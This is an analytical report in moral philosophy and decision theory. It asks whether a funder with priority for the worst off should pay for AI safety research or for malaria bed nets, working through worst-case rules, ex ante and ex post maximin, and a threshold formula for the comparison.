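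In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. Ambiguity-averse people have no sharp probabilities and decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk-avoidant people give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for worst-case reasoning, and that either attitude, unlike maximin, can give some weight to outcomes other than the worst.

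Ambiguity-aversion may not favour AI safety, because the funder is unsure how likely the grant is to make a difference as well as how dangerous AI is. Pessimism about the grant counts against safety, even though pessimism about the danger favours it. If the evidence does not exclude the possibility that *d* is zero, a funder who judges each option by its least favourable probabilities will buy nets. This is Bostrom's objection applied to probabilities instead of outcomes.

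Risk-avoidance works differently. As Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, explains, Buchak adds a risk function to the usual probabilities and utilities. For an option with only two possible values, her formula is

value = low + *r*(*p*) × (high − low),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is the risk function. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the chance of the better outcome counts for less, so the chooser is more cautious. If *r*(*p*) is zero for every *p* below one, the chooser follows outcome maximin.

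Suppose that AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous. For each risk function, the table gives the reduction in risk that safety work must achieve before a funder with that function prefers safety work to nets for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

| Risk function | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| *p* (expected value) | 30 |
| *p*² | 14 |
| *p*⁴ | 8 |
| *p*²⁰ | 31 |
| Outcome maximin | 50, the whole risk |

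The reductions are so large because only three lives are at stake, but they still show how caution affects the case for safety work. Some caution strengthens the case because the funder gives more weight to preventing the catastrophe. An extremely cautious funder, however, gives nearly all the weight to the outcome in which safety work has failed. Nets are one year better in that outcome, so this funder would choose nets over AI safety.

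Buchak's approach also sensibly permits the traveller to risk the flight for a much better job. If the chance of a crash is one in a million and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the crash counts as if its probability were only about two in a million.

The drawback is that the funder has to estimate *q* and *d* after all, and the extra weight may be small. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a cut in the risk from 10% to 9.99% counts for about 1.8 times as much as in an ordinary expected-value calculation. That would matter in a close comparison, but it would not give AI safety automatic priority over saving children from malaria. Someone also has to defend a particular risk function. In the later paper *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak argues that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each give donors good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving everything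 to the most promising one. If the funder could split the grant, moderate caution might support paying for some of each.

### Rawls's conditions and AI risk

If a funder found safety work that removed the risk, outcome maximin would favour it, but the funder would still have to show that maximin is a reasonable rule to follow. Rawls's three conditions for using maximin concern unreliable probabilities, small gains above the guaranteed minimum, and outcomes that one could hardly accept.

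There is a fairly good case that the probabilities are unreliable. Sunstein asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm in the next 50 years and sees no basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. There is no series of similar events to calculate a frequency from. Although researchers publish estimates of AI risk, Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's warning that it is always possible to get a number out of someone, but that acting on it may not be rational.

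Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that people can often put bounds on a risk. A funder who is confident that the risk is between 1% and 5% cannot calculate an exact expected value, but knows far more than the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Those bounds may be enough to choose between some options without any worst-case rule.

Ignorance of the probabilities would not be enough to justify maximin anyway. Hubin (1980) points out in *Minimizing Maximin* that a person who knows no probabilities could just as well choose the option with the best possible outcome. He reads one of Rawls's arguments for maximin as a claim that the cautious option is at least roughly as good as its rivals in every state and vastly better in some. This is a good reason to choose the cautious option only if the states in which it is vastly better have a non-negligible probability. In the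 choice about AI, that probability is *d*. A funder therefore needs at least a rough idea of whether the grant would work, even to defend a rule that ignores probabilities.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, but rich people may come close. Gardiner imagines that the world could avoid catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by slowing its accumulation of luxury goods by two years. This might cost an enormous amount of money, yet people might have little reason to mind. A wealthy country that waited a few more years for advanced AI could be in a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Aldred's interpretation, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Human extinction is an obvious candidate for such an outcome.

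But Cleo has no decent minimum to fall back on. If the money goes to safety, her guaranteed outcome is death at five, and when AI is benign she gives up 35 years of life. In Rawls's argument, the same person gives up the possible gains and gets the protection. Here Cleo gives up the gains, while Ada and Ben get the protection. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make a similar point against applying Rawls's reasoning to climate policy, arguing that the people now alive are not a single decision-maker and that many live in dire straits.

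The poor may also have a great deal to gain from AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money and health. He compares this with genetically modified food, where strict regulation might deny people in extreme poverty a cheap source of nutrition. If advanced AI led to a cheap cure for malaria, delaying it would harm children like Cleo far more than it would harm Ada. This objection applies mainly to policies that slow AI down. A research grant need not delay anything, but it uses money that could have bought nets.

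Sunstein doubts that maximin is of much use if it applies only when people care little about what they are giving up, since such people would not need a theory to tell them to avoid a catastrophe. Gardiner replies that a sacrifice can be large in dollars and still matter little compared with what it prevents, so the dispute is about how to interpret the condition. That reply seems right for luxury goods, but it does not help with bed nets, because giving one up is a small sacrifice in dollars that matters enormously to the child who would have slept under it.

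Lowering the standard for an acceptable minimum would not solve the problem. Hubin argues that Rawls faces a dilemma. If the minimum is high enough that people care little about having more, it may be impossible to guarantee to everyone. If it is low enough to guarantee, people will still care a lot about having more. A guarantee of the present minimum would give someone in extreme poverty very little.

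Extinction counts as an unacceptable outcome, since hardly anyone would accept the death of everyone alive. But Rawls also requires the cautious option to have no unacceptable outcomes, and AI safety could meet that requirement only if we assume the work cannot fail. Even on that assumption, Cleo dies at five of a disease that a net would have prevented, and her parents could hardly accept that either.

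Real precautions also tend to be less well defined than the options in Rawls's argument. Steigleder and colleagues observe that nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like, and that measures against climate change can themselves carry catastrophic risks. Similarly, someone funding AI safety cannot be sure which research would make advanced AI safe.

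Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Whether a donor can say the same depends on who goes without because of the extra precautions. A society can more easily afford to be too careful if the money would otherwise have gone on luxuries rather than bed nets.

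Rawls's conditions would fit much better if one policy removed the danger from AI and left enough money to buy the nets. Ada, Ben and Cleo would then have 80, 50 and 40 good years in every state. A funder would choose that policy whether they were following outcome maximin, following person maximin or maximising expected years. Harsanyi thought that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only in cases like this, where the option it selects has the highest expected utility, or close to it.

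## Identifying the worst-off person

A funder following person maximin has to know who the worst-off person is. This was easy with Ada, Ben and Cleo, because there were only three of them and the example measured everyone by good years lived. With eight billion people, the funder has to decide whether to compare individuals or social classes, what to measure, and whether to count a person's condition now or over a whole life. Depending on these decisions, the worst-off person could be a farm labourer, an office worker in pain or a rich couple's baby.

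### Individuals or social classes

Rawls compares classes, using representative persons, because he thinks a theory with too many positions would be unmanageable. Farmers, for example, can be divided into dairy farmers and wheat farmers, and each group will be hurt by some policy. Free trade may put workers in one industry out of work and still be just, if it is best from the standpoint of equal citizens or of the least advantaged. Rawls therefore mainly considers the positions in which people start life.

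In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggests two ways to identify the least advantaged. One is to choose a social position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and include everyone with roughly that income and wealth or less. The other is to include everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. Rawls admits that any such line is somewhat arbitrary. The *Restatement* describes the least advantaged more simply, as the income class with the lowest expectations.

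Rawls meant these definitions for a single society, but a funder can estimate the half-median line for the whole world. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day. The median must therefore be a little higher than that, and half the median a little over $4. The World Bank sets its extreme poverty line at $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices adjusted for each country's purchasing power, and estimates that 811 million people, one in ten, are below it in 2026. Rawls's line would put many more people in the bottom class, and their average prospects would be better than those of the extreme poor.

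However the funder defines the classes, a class's average can rise while its worst-off member loses. Suppose that AI is benign and nobody buys nets, so Ben has 50 good years and Cleo has 5. A project that gave Ben ten more years and took two from Cleo would raise their average from 27.5 to 31.5. Someone comparing classes would approve of the project, but someone following person maximin would reject it. Rawls can reasonably defend comparing classes when writing a tax code, because legislators cannot know what will happen to each taxpayer. That defence is weaker for a donor who can see that Cleo in particular will lose.

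### Primary goods, income and well-being

Rawls measures how well off a class is by an index of primary goods, but income and wealth mostly determine the ranking, because citizens of a just society all have the same basic liberties and he assumes that people with more money usually have more authority too. He prefers this index to a measure of happiness because it relies on facts that anyone can check. A government using it also doesn't need to judge how well people spend what they have.

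Ferret Mas (2023), in *Rawls's Difference Principle, the Trickle-Down Economy and Climate Change*, contrasts this approach with welfarism, which compares people by how well their lives go, for example by how far they get what they want. He points out that Rawls thought primary goods were the right standard for designing political and economic institutions, and did not offer them as an account of well-being.

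The two measures give different answers when people have different needs. Someone who must pay for a wheelchair and a carer can do much less with a given income than someone in good health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Eva Kittay, Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen criticised Rawls's definition of the least advantaged because it leaves out the needs of people with serious disabilities. Rawls agreed that it would be unfair to apply the same index to them, but assigned their care to other principles, including fair equality of opportunity. He limited the difference principle to people who are in the normal range of health and take a full part in economic life.

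Another reason Rawls set illness aside at the start is that he thought hard cases could "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. For most donors, children dying of malaria are such people. A funder who counts good years has therefore already given up Rawls's measure. That seems right for this choice, since an index of income would miss most of what a bed net does for a child.

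Even researchers who agree to measure poverty get different totals. The United Nations Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford publish an index that covers housing, sanitation, electricity, cooking fuel, food and education. Their 2026 edition puts 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, more than half of them children, according to the Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). That total is rough because the index had new data for only 13 of its 108 countries. The World Bank's figure for 2026 is also rough because it is a nowcast, an estimate for a year that household surveys do not yet cover.

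### A person's condition now or over a whole life

Poverty counts measure how people live at one time. The three people below show how much this affects who counts as worst off. The baby's income is her parents' income divided among the family.

| | Income per day | Condition today | Good years in whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer | $2.50 | Healthy | 65 |
| Office worker | $60 | In severe pain | 45 |
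| Rich couple's newborn | $200 | Dying in her sleep | 0 |

The labourer is worst off by income, and the office worker is worst off by present suffering. Over a whole life, the baby is by far the worst off, although she was born into the richest of the three families.

On a whole-life measure, then, the worst-off people are generally those who die youngest. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) gives the latest United Nations estimates, in which about 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them in their first month. Poverty contributes heavily to these deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa had 58% of the deaths under five, and UNICEF's *The neonatal period is the most vulnerable time for a child* estimates that newborns there died in their first month at more than 11 times the Western European rate.

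But the children who die and the people who live on the least are different groups. For every child under five who dies in a year, about 165 people live in extreme poverty, so even if all those children had been extremely poor, they would make up less than 1% of the extreme poor. A labourer who has lived to 45 on two dollars a day has had a hard life, but a far longer one than a child who dies at two.

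Philosophers and health economists disagree about which period of a person's life matters. In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams defended a whole-life view with his "fair innings" argument. It holds that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, perhaps seventy years, so that someone who dies sooner has been cheated and someone who lives longer is on borrowed time. A hospital that can save either a child of five or a man of eighty should therefore save the child. A whole-life view also avoids counting a penniless medical student among the worst-off people in the country, since she will probably be well enough off later to make up for her years of poverty.

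The main argument against the whole-life view is about pain. Suppose a woman of 85 is in agony, a woman of 30 has a moderate headache, and a doctor has one dose of painkiller. The younger woman has had far fewer good years, so on the whole-life view she is worse off and has the stronger claim. Most people would treat the older woman. A defender of the whole-life view can reply that the reason to treat her is that the drug does more good for someone in agony, not that she is worse off. But many people would still treat the older woman first if the drug reduced both women's pain by the same amount, which is hard to explain on the whole-life view.

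Norway had to choose between these views for its health service. In 2014 a government commission proposed giving patients more priority the more healthy years they stood to lose over their whole lives. Critics said this would discriminate against the old, and the government decided to use the severity of the patient's condition instead.

Some writers who consider people's whole lives still do not give the youngest top priority. Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a system for rationing scarce treatments that ranks adolescents and young adults ahead of infants. One of their reasons is that a teenager has already received years of care and education, which an early death would waste. That may be a good reason to save the teenager, but it does not show that the teenager is worse off than the infant.

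The whole-life measure seems better for choosing between bed nets and AI safety, because both are mainly ways of preventing deaths and the dead have no present condition to measure. If a child in extreme poverty dies, the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty falls by one, so a funder who cared only about that count would have to treat her death as progress. The argument about pain still shows that good years over a lifetime are not all that matters, and a funder who also cares about present suffering will need some way to weigh it against those years.

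### When the options change who is at the bottom

Under person maximin and the difference principle, who is worst off can depend on which grant the funder makes, so the funder cannot first find the worst-off person and then ask which grant would help them most. In a footnote to the *Restatement*, Rawls explains that "the least advantaged" is not a rigid designator, the philosopher Saul Kripke's term for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. The name "Cleo" is a rigid designator because it always refers to Cleo, but "the worst-off person" refers to whoever is worst off under the option in question. Rawls adds that the least advantaged are never identifiable as men or women, say, or as Indians or British. Many of them may have been born poor or had bad luck, but that is not what makes them the least advantaged.

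Suppose AI is benign and the funder can pay for Cleo's malaria treatment in two ways. If the funder closes the clinic that keeps Ben alive, the savings pay for the best treatment, and Cleo has 40 good years and Ben 30. If the clinic stays open, there is less money for Cleo, who has 35 good years while Ben has 50. A donor who picks out Cleo because she would die at five without help, and then does the most for her, closes the clinic. Someone following person maximin compares Ben's 30 years if the clinic closes with Cleo's 35 if it stays open, and keeps it open.

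The footnote also raises a problem for Rawls. He defends the difference principle partly by saying that under it the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off. Otsuka warns that this claim faces serious difficulties unless the same people are worse off under every system. Suppose carpenters earn 30 and programmers 50 under one tax system, while carpenters earn 80 and programmers 25 under another. The difference principle selects the first system, because its lowest income is 30 rather than 25. But programmers earn 25 more under the first system than under the second, while carpenters, who are the worse off under the first, earn 50 less.

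Identifying who would be worst off under each option is especially hard with AI safety, because a catastrophe could change who that is.

### The fixed floor

A fourth person in the example, Dara, is born with a fatal malformation to a poor family. She dies within hours whatever the funder does, so her position is approximately zero.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nets | (80, 50, 40, 0) | (40, 30, 6, 0) |
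| Fund AI safety | (80, 50, 5, 0) | (80, 50, 5, 0) |

The lowest position is now zero in every cell, so person maximin gives no reason to prefer either option to the other, or to burning the money. Cleo could gain 35 years from a net, but she is no longer the worst-off person.

There are many real children like Dara. WHO's *Newborn mortality* (2024) reports that about 1 million newborns die each year within 24 hours of birth. UNICEF's *The first month of life is the most vulnerable period* gives a lower figure, about a third of the 2.3 million newborn deaths in 2022, or just under 800,000. Good care could save most newborns who die, but no donor could save all of them. Even the country with the lowest rate in WHO's figures lost 0.7 newborns for every 1,000 births. If the whole world did as well, more than 90,000 newborns would still die each year. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026),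 from UN IGME, the United Nations group that produces these estimates, reports that congenital anomalies make up a growing share of young children's deaths where survival has improved.

Saving one of these babies would not raise the lowest position, because another would die just as young. The funder would have to save them all. If the ranking includes people who have already died, even that would not raise the lowest position, because nobody can lengthen the life of a baby who died in 1850.

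A different measure of well-being would change who is worst off. If years of severe suffering have negative value, the worst-off person may be someone who lives for decades in terrible pain, since Dara's few hours would be better than that. But a grant for nets or for AI safety would still be very unlikely to reach that person.

### Leximin, classes and expected positions

Leximin looks like the easiest repair. Dara's zeros tie, so the funder moves on to the second-lowest position, which is Cleo's, and buys nets in both states, as before.

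Leximin gives priority to the youngest deaths that a funder can prevent or delay, and malaria mostly kills children after their first month. On UNICEF's figures, it caused 17% of deaths between one month and five years, or roughly 440,000 in 2024. Keeping premature babies warm prevents earlier deaths, so under leximin a funder would generally choose that over bed nets. If the only choice were between keeping one dying baby alive for a second day and saving a thousand three-year-olds from malaria, leximin would require the extra day, even if the baby were in an expensive hospital in a rich country. Leximin applied to whole lives therefore supports helping the people who would die youngest, and only indirectly supports helping the global poor.

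Comparing classes avoids this problem because one short life does not determine the average by itself. If Ben, Cleo and Dara make up the poor class and AI is benign, their average is 30 good years with nets and about 18 with safety, so the funder again has a reason to buy nets. But if AI is dangerous, the averages favour safety because they include the years that Ben would lose.

However, the funder has to explain why babies with fatal malformations are not a class of their own, with an average close to zero. Rawls can answer that a class is a social starting place and that his principle assumes normal health. A funder whose whole purpose is to prevent deaths from disease cannot easily make that assumption.

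Philosophers also disagree about what the difference principle requires once the classes are settled. Ferret Mas defends a reading on which a society that has secured a minimum for everyone need not raise the lowest class any further, as long as it does not let inequality grow at that class's expense. On this reading, the principle may permit several options even after the classes have been compared. The reading makes little difference to people in extreme poverty, who are far below any reasonable minimum.

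The remaining fix is to compare expected positions, where a person's expected position is the average of their possible fates, weighted by probability. Imagine a thousand newborns in a poor district. If the district matches the global average, about 17 will die in their first month, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose bed nets would save five of the others from malaria and give each of them 50 more good years. Averaged over the thousand children, those 250 years raise each child's expected position by three months. The lowest expected position rises too, even though the shortest life in the district will be just as short.

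This works only while the children's prospects look alike. Once a doctor diagnoses a fatal malformation in one of them, that child's expected lifespan falls to a few hours, and nets cannot raise it. To keep treating the children's prospects as alike, the funder would have to ignore the diagnosis and use the prospects that every child seemed to have at birth.

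## Where probabilities enter the calculation

Person maximin ranks outcomes, but a grant can lead to different outcomes, so the funder has to decide when to bring in the probabilities. The funder can use them to average each person's possible fates and then find the person with the lowest average, as in the example of the thousand newborns above. Or the funder can first find the lowest position in each possible outcome and then use the probabilities to average those positions. Economists call the first method ex ante (before the event) and the second ex post (after it).

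### Two orders and a coin toss

Let *p*ₛ be the probability of state *s*. Under ex ante person maximin, the funder should

choose *a* to maximise minᵢ Σₛ *p*ₛ *w*ᵢ(*a*, *s*),

which is the lowest expected position. Under ex post person maximin, the funder should

choose *a* to maximise Σₛ *p*ₛ minᵢ *w*ᵢ(*a*, *s*),

which is the expected lowest position.

The ex ante and ex post orders can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a funder can either give two people 4 each or toss a fair coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. With the toss, each person has an expected position of 5, so a funder using the ex ante order tosses the coin. But one of them will end up with 0 however it lands, so the expected lowest position is 0, and a funder using the ex post order gives them 4 each.

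The ex post value of an option is never higher than its ex ante value. In any state, the lowest position is no higher than anyone's position, so its average over the states is no higher than anyone's average, including the lowest average. The two values are equal only if the same person is at the bottom, perhaps jointly, in every state that might occur. In the original example, Cleo is at the bottom in every cell, so the order makes no difference and the funder buys nets either way.

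### Dora and Ben

Now suppose that Cleo is absent and Ben shares the world with Dora, a rich one-year-old. The probability of an AI catastrophe, *q*, is 10%.

| | No catastrophe (90%) | Catastrophe in two years (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 80 | 3 | 72.3 |
| Ben | 50 | 30 | 48 |
| Lowest position in the state | 50 | 3 | 45.3 |

Ben has the lowest expected position, at 48, and the expected lowest position is 45.3. If safety work removed the risk entirely, Ben would be at the bottom with a certain 50, so both values would be 50. Removing the risk is therefore worth 2 under the ex ante order and 4.7 under the ex post order.

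This can decide which project gets funded. Suppose the alternative to safety work is a health project that gives Ben three more good years if there is no catastrophe. The health project raises both values by 2.7. A funder using the ex ante order pays for the health project, since 2.7 is more than 2, and a funder using the ex post order pays for safety work.

The orders differ because the catastrophe changes who is worst off. Under the ex ante order, the funder looks at Ben throughout. He loses 20 years in a catastrophe, so lowering the risk by *d* is worth 20*d*. Under the ex post order, the funder looks at Ben if there is no catastrophe and at Dora if there is one. The lowest position therefore falls by 47 years in a catastrophe, and the same reduction in risk is worth 47*d*. If Dora were 35 years old instead of one, she would be better off than Ben in both states, and the two orders would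 give the same value.

For small reductions in risk, the comparison also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. When *q* is above about 53%, Dora's expected position is lower than Ben's. A small reduction is then worth 77*d* under the ex ante order, because Dora would lose 77 years. Under the ex post order it is still worth 47*d*.

The extra weight that AI risk gets at 10% does not come from everyone dying together. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) compares three hazards that each threaten two people and have one expected death. In the first, exactly one person dies, and each is equally likely to be the one. In the second, each has a separate 50% chance of dying. In the third, a single 50% chance decides whether both die or neither does. Suppose that someone who dies has 30 good years and someone who survives has 80. Each person's expected position is 55 in all three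 cases, so the ex ante values are equal. The expected lowest position is 30 if exactly one dies, 42.5 if the risks are separate and 55 if the two share the same fate. A funder using the ex post order therefore considers the shared hazard the least bad.

Many people would expect the opposite because they dread shared catastrophes. Fleurbaey suggests that this dread comes from worry about the generations that would follow, and he thinks those generations should be counted directly. An AI catastrophe weighs more under the ex post order only because it leaves someone worse off than the worst-off person would otherwise have been.

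### Why states against persons is not the whole dispute

It is tempting to describe the disagreement between outcome maximin and person maximin as one about whether to protect against bad states or to help badly-off people. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also treats states and people as parallel, but she assumes that distributions between people involve no risk. When there are several people and several states, a funder who takes the minimum over both gets the same answer in either order:

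minₛ minᵢ *w*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) = minᵢ minₛ *w*ᵢ(*a*, *s*).

Both sides equal the lowest number in the option's table. For Dora and Ben, the lowest positions in the two states are 50 and 3, and the lower of these is 3. Dora's worst fate is 3 and Ben's is 30, so the minimum is again 3. Averaging over states and adding over people also give the same result in either order, since the sum of everyone's expected positions equals the expected sum. The order matters in person maximin because the funder averages over states but takes a minimum over people.

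The disagreement about AI safety therefore depends on two other choices. The funder can value an outcome by its total or its lowest position, and can average over the states or go by the worst one. If there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and safety work always succeeds, the four combinations give these results for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

| | Average over the states | Worst state only |
|---|---|---|
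| Total years | Nets, 160.6 to 135 | Safety, 135 to 76 |
| Lowest position | Nets, 36.6 to 5 | Nets, 6 to 5 |

Safety wins only when the funder values outcomes by total years and considers only the worst state. If either choice changes, nets win. The top left result depends on the probability, because safety would have the higher expected total if *q* were above about 37%.

### What Mongin and Pivato prove

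The economists Mongin and Pivato (2021) argue in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* that Rawls and his critics overlooked uncertainty about how much a society will have to share. The debate was about people who do not know who they will be, but a society can know who everyone is and still face this other uncertainty, as it does with AI risk. Rawls's use of representative persons does not remove the problem, because averaging over a class evens out luck that affects its members separately, but not an event that affects the whole class at once.

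Their opening example compares laissez-faire with social insurance. One person is exposed to bad luck, such as an illness, and the other is not.

| | Exposed person, bad state | Exposed person, good state | Other person, both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Insurance | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the bad state has a probability of 30%, the ex ante order ranks laissez-faire above insurance, by 2.5 to 2, while the ex post order ranks insurance above laissez-faire, by 1.7 to 1.45. Both orders rank laissez-faire higher when the probability is below 20% and insurance higher when it is above 40%.

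Mongin and Pivato prove their results for a broad family of rules. Each rule permits certain ways of weighting people and scores a distribution by the lowest weighted average they produce. Person maximin is the extreme case, in which all the weight may fall on one person. Milder rules limit how much weight anyone can have, so gains to better-off people still count.

They show that the ex ante order follows if a society judges each person's prospects by expected value and applies one of these rules to policies without risk. The ex post order follows if the society applies the rule separately in each state and uses expected value for policies that treat everyone alike.

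A society might want both to judge each person's prospects without looking at anyone else's and to judge the distribution in each state without looking at the other states. Mongin and Pivato prove that, given some mild technical conditions, this is possible only if everyone has a fixed weight. The society then maximises a weighted sum of expected positions and gives no special priority to whoever is worst off.

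They also prove that the ex post order is at least as egalitarian as the ex ante order. This means that whenever a funder using the ex ante order would give everyone the same guaranteed amount rather than accept some risky or unequal policy, a funder using the ex post order with the same weights and probabilities would too. In the coin toss, the ex ante funder requires a guarantee of at least 5 each, while the ex post funder would accept any amount above zero.

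Even so, Mongin and Pivato propose a mixture of the ex post and ex ante orders rather than the ex post order alone. They consider three policies for two people, each involving a fair coin. Under X, the coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Under Y, one gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the coin decides which. Under Z, the first person gets 1 and the second gets 0 however the coin lands. They think X is better than Y because it produces equal results, and Y is better than Z because it gives equal chances. But the ex ante order ranks X and Y equally, and the ex post order ranks Y and Z equally. Averaging the values the two orders assign gives ½ for X, ¼ for Y and 0 for Z, which is the ranking they want.

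For Dora and Ben, an equal mixture ranks safety above the health project, 50 to 49.35. The project would rank higher only if the ex ante value had more than about 74% of the weight. Fleurbaey objects to such mixtures because he thinks they combine the drawbacks of both orders.

### Judging by prospects

The argument for the ex ante order is based on each person's interests. Both people in the coin toss expect 5 if the funder tosses and 4 if not, so refusing to toss gives both a worse prospect. This reasoning follows the ex ante Pareto principle, which is that we should choose an option if it has a higher expected value for every person than any other option. Ex ante contractualism has a similar appeal. Under it, whether a policy is acceptable depends on whether anyone could reasonably object to it, given their prospects under that policy.

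Public bodies sometimes reason this way. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision against recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have helped some women who would otherwise die early of cancer. Manski notes that societies also accept randomised medical trials, in which patients have the same chance of each treatment but then receive different ones.

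Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the ex ante Pareto principle in cases like the coin toss. They imagine a stranger, Teresa, who can give two children who are going blind one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with considerable impairment, at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get full sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected value of 0.825, so the principle favours it.

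But the expected value is the same for both children only because nobody knows who will be lucky. If Teresa knew whether it would be Adam or Bill, she would think his gain did not justify leaving the other at 0.65, and she would give them the first medicine. She therefore already knows which medicine she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational to choose the other. The argument requires only enough priority for the worse off to prefer 0.8 for each child to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other, which is a weaker condition than maximin.

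The argument from full information also supports giving 4 to each person instead of tossing the coin, but it does not settle the choice between Ben's health project and AI safety, because the better choice depends on information the funder lacks. The health project would be better if the funder knew that no catastrophe was coming, and AI safety would be better if the funder knew that one was.

### Judging by results

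Fleurbaey has another argument that does cover the AI case. If the funder ranks certain outcomes by their lowest position, then 80 for Dora and 50 for Ben is as good as 50 each, and 3 for Dora and 30 for Ben is as good as 3 each. It seems reasonable that replacing the outcome in each state with an equally good one should not change a gamble's value. Dora and Ben's situation is therefore as good as one with a 90% chance that both have 50 and a 10% chance that both have 3. In that situation they always do equally well, so the funder can go by their shared expected position, which is 45.3, the ex post value.

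Someone who prefers the ex ante value of 48 has to reject the replacement step. Fleurbaey illustrates what this can involve with a climate change example. Suppose that either hot regions will suffer and cold ones gain, or the reverse, and that either way the resulting distribution will be much worse than today's. If everyone's chances of gaining and losing balance out, nobody's expected position falls, so the change is harmless under the ex ante order even though it is certain to make things worse.

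The best reply is that chances matter for fairness. The economist Peter Diamond compared giving a prize to one of two people outright with tossing a coin to decide who gets it. One person goes without either way, so the ex post values are the same, but the coin toss seems fairer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that if this is right, the funder should include the fairness in the description of the outcome, because losing after a fair chance is different from never having had one. The argument from full information then withstands this objection, but the funder has to decide how much a fair chance is worth compared with good years of life.

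That question also matters for Dora and Ben. Dora had a 90% chance of 80 good years, while Ben could never have had more than 50, so there is some reason to think Ben has the stronger claim. But if Dora dies at three, her chance of a long life does not give her any more years. A funder who cares about whole lives because of what happens to people like Cleo should probably find the second point more persuasive.

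Another difficulty with the ex post order is that the value of protecting one person can depend on people whom the choice does not affect. Fleurbaey regards this as a serious challenge. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. If she is the only person, the two options are equally good. If Bob is also there and has 2 whatever happens, Ann's gamble lowers the expected lowest position from 2 to 1, so it now looks worse, although it does not affect Bob.

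In the real world, some newborn will die within hours of birth in every state, so the expected lowest position is close to zero and protecting Dora does not change it. Fleurbaey's ex post version of leximin breaks this tie. Under it, the funder averages the lowest position over the states, then the second-lowest and so on, and chooses by the first of these averages that differs between the options. The second-lowest position can belong to different people in different states, such as a poor child if there is no catastrophe and a rich child if there is one.

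## Whether AI deaths that shorten poor lives close the gap

An AI catastrophe would kill the global poor along with everyone else. A person's position covers their whole life, so if Ben dies at thirty instead of fifty, he is even worse off than poverty alone would have made him. A funder who cares only about the worst off therefore has a reason to care about AI risk, even if they don't care about the rich or the survival of the species.

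Aid to a child is worth much less if the child dies in an AI catastrophe two years later, so AI risk lowers the value of the aid. Safety work that succeeds also protects every poor person, including those no charity will reach.

All of this seems right, but it shows only that the poor have a stake in AI safety. They also have a stake in aid, so the funder still has to compare the two.

Several writers come close to making this comparison. Rethink Priorities grants that work against existential risk might spare us all an early death, but holds that each person's claim to it is weak. Two rough estimates that count only people now alive disagree. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* finds such work cost-effective, but less so than the best global health programmes, while *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* ranks work on AI risk above bed nets.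 Both look for the cheapest way to save lives or years of life in general, rather than the best way to help the worst off. None of these works derives the threshold below, which this report works out from the definitions of *q* and *d*.

### The threshold for one person

Suppose a cash transfer would give Ben 55 good years instead of 50 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe in two years would leave him with 30 either way. A funder who goes by Ben's expected position can work out what each grant is worth to him:

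- With neither grant, he expects 50(1 − *q*) + 30*q* good years.
- The transfer adds 5(1 − *q*), because he gets the five extra years only if he survives.
- Safety work adds 20*d*, as it did in the example with Dora.

Safety work is better for Ben when

20*d* > 5(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 10%, the transfer is worth 4.5 years to him and removing the whole risk is worth only 2, so the transfer helps him more than even perfect safety work would. At 20%, both are worth 4 years. Above that, removing the whole risk is better.

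The general form is

*d* × *L* > *b* × (1 − *q*),

where *L* is the number of good years that a catastrophe would take from the person and *b* is the number that aid would add if the person survives.

Real safety work would remove only part of the risk, which raises the threshold quickly.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes | How high *q* must be before safety is better for Ben |
|---|---|
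| All of it | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A tenth | 71% |
| A hundredth | 96% |

By the same formula, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe reduces the value of the transfer by only a tenth. The risk would make helping people live longer pointless only if AI were nearly certain to kill them anyway.

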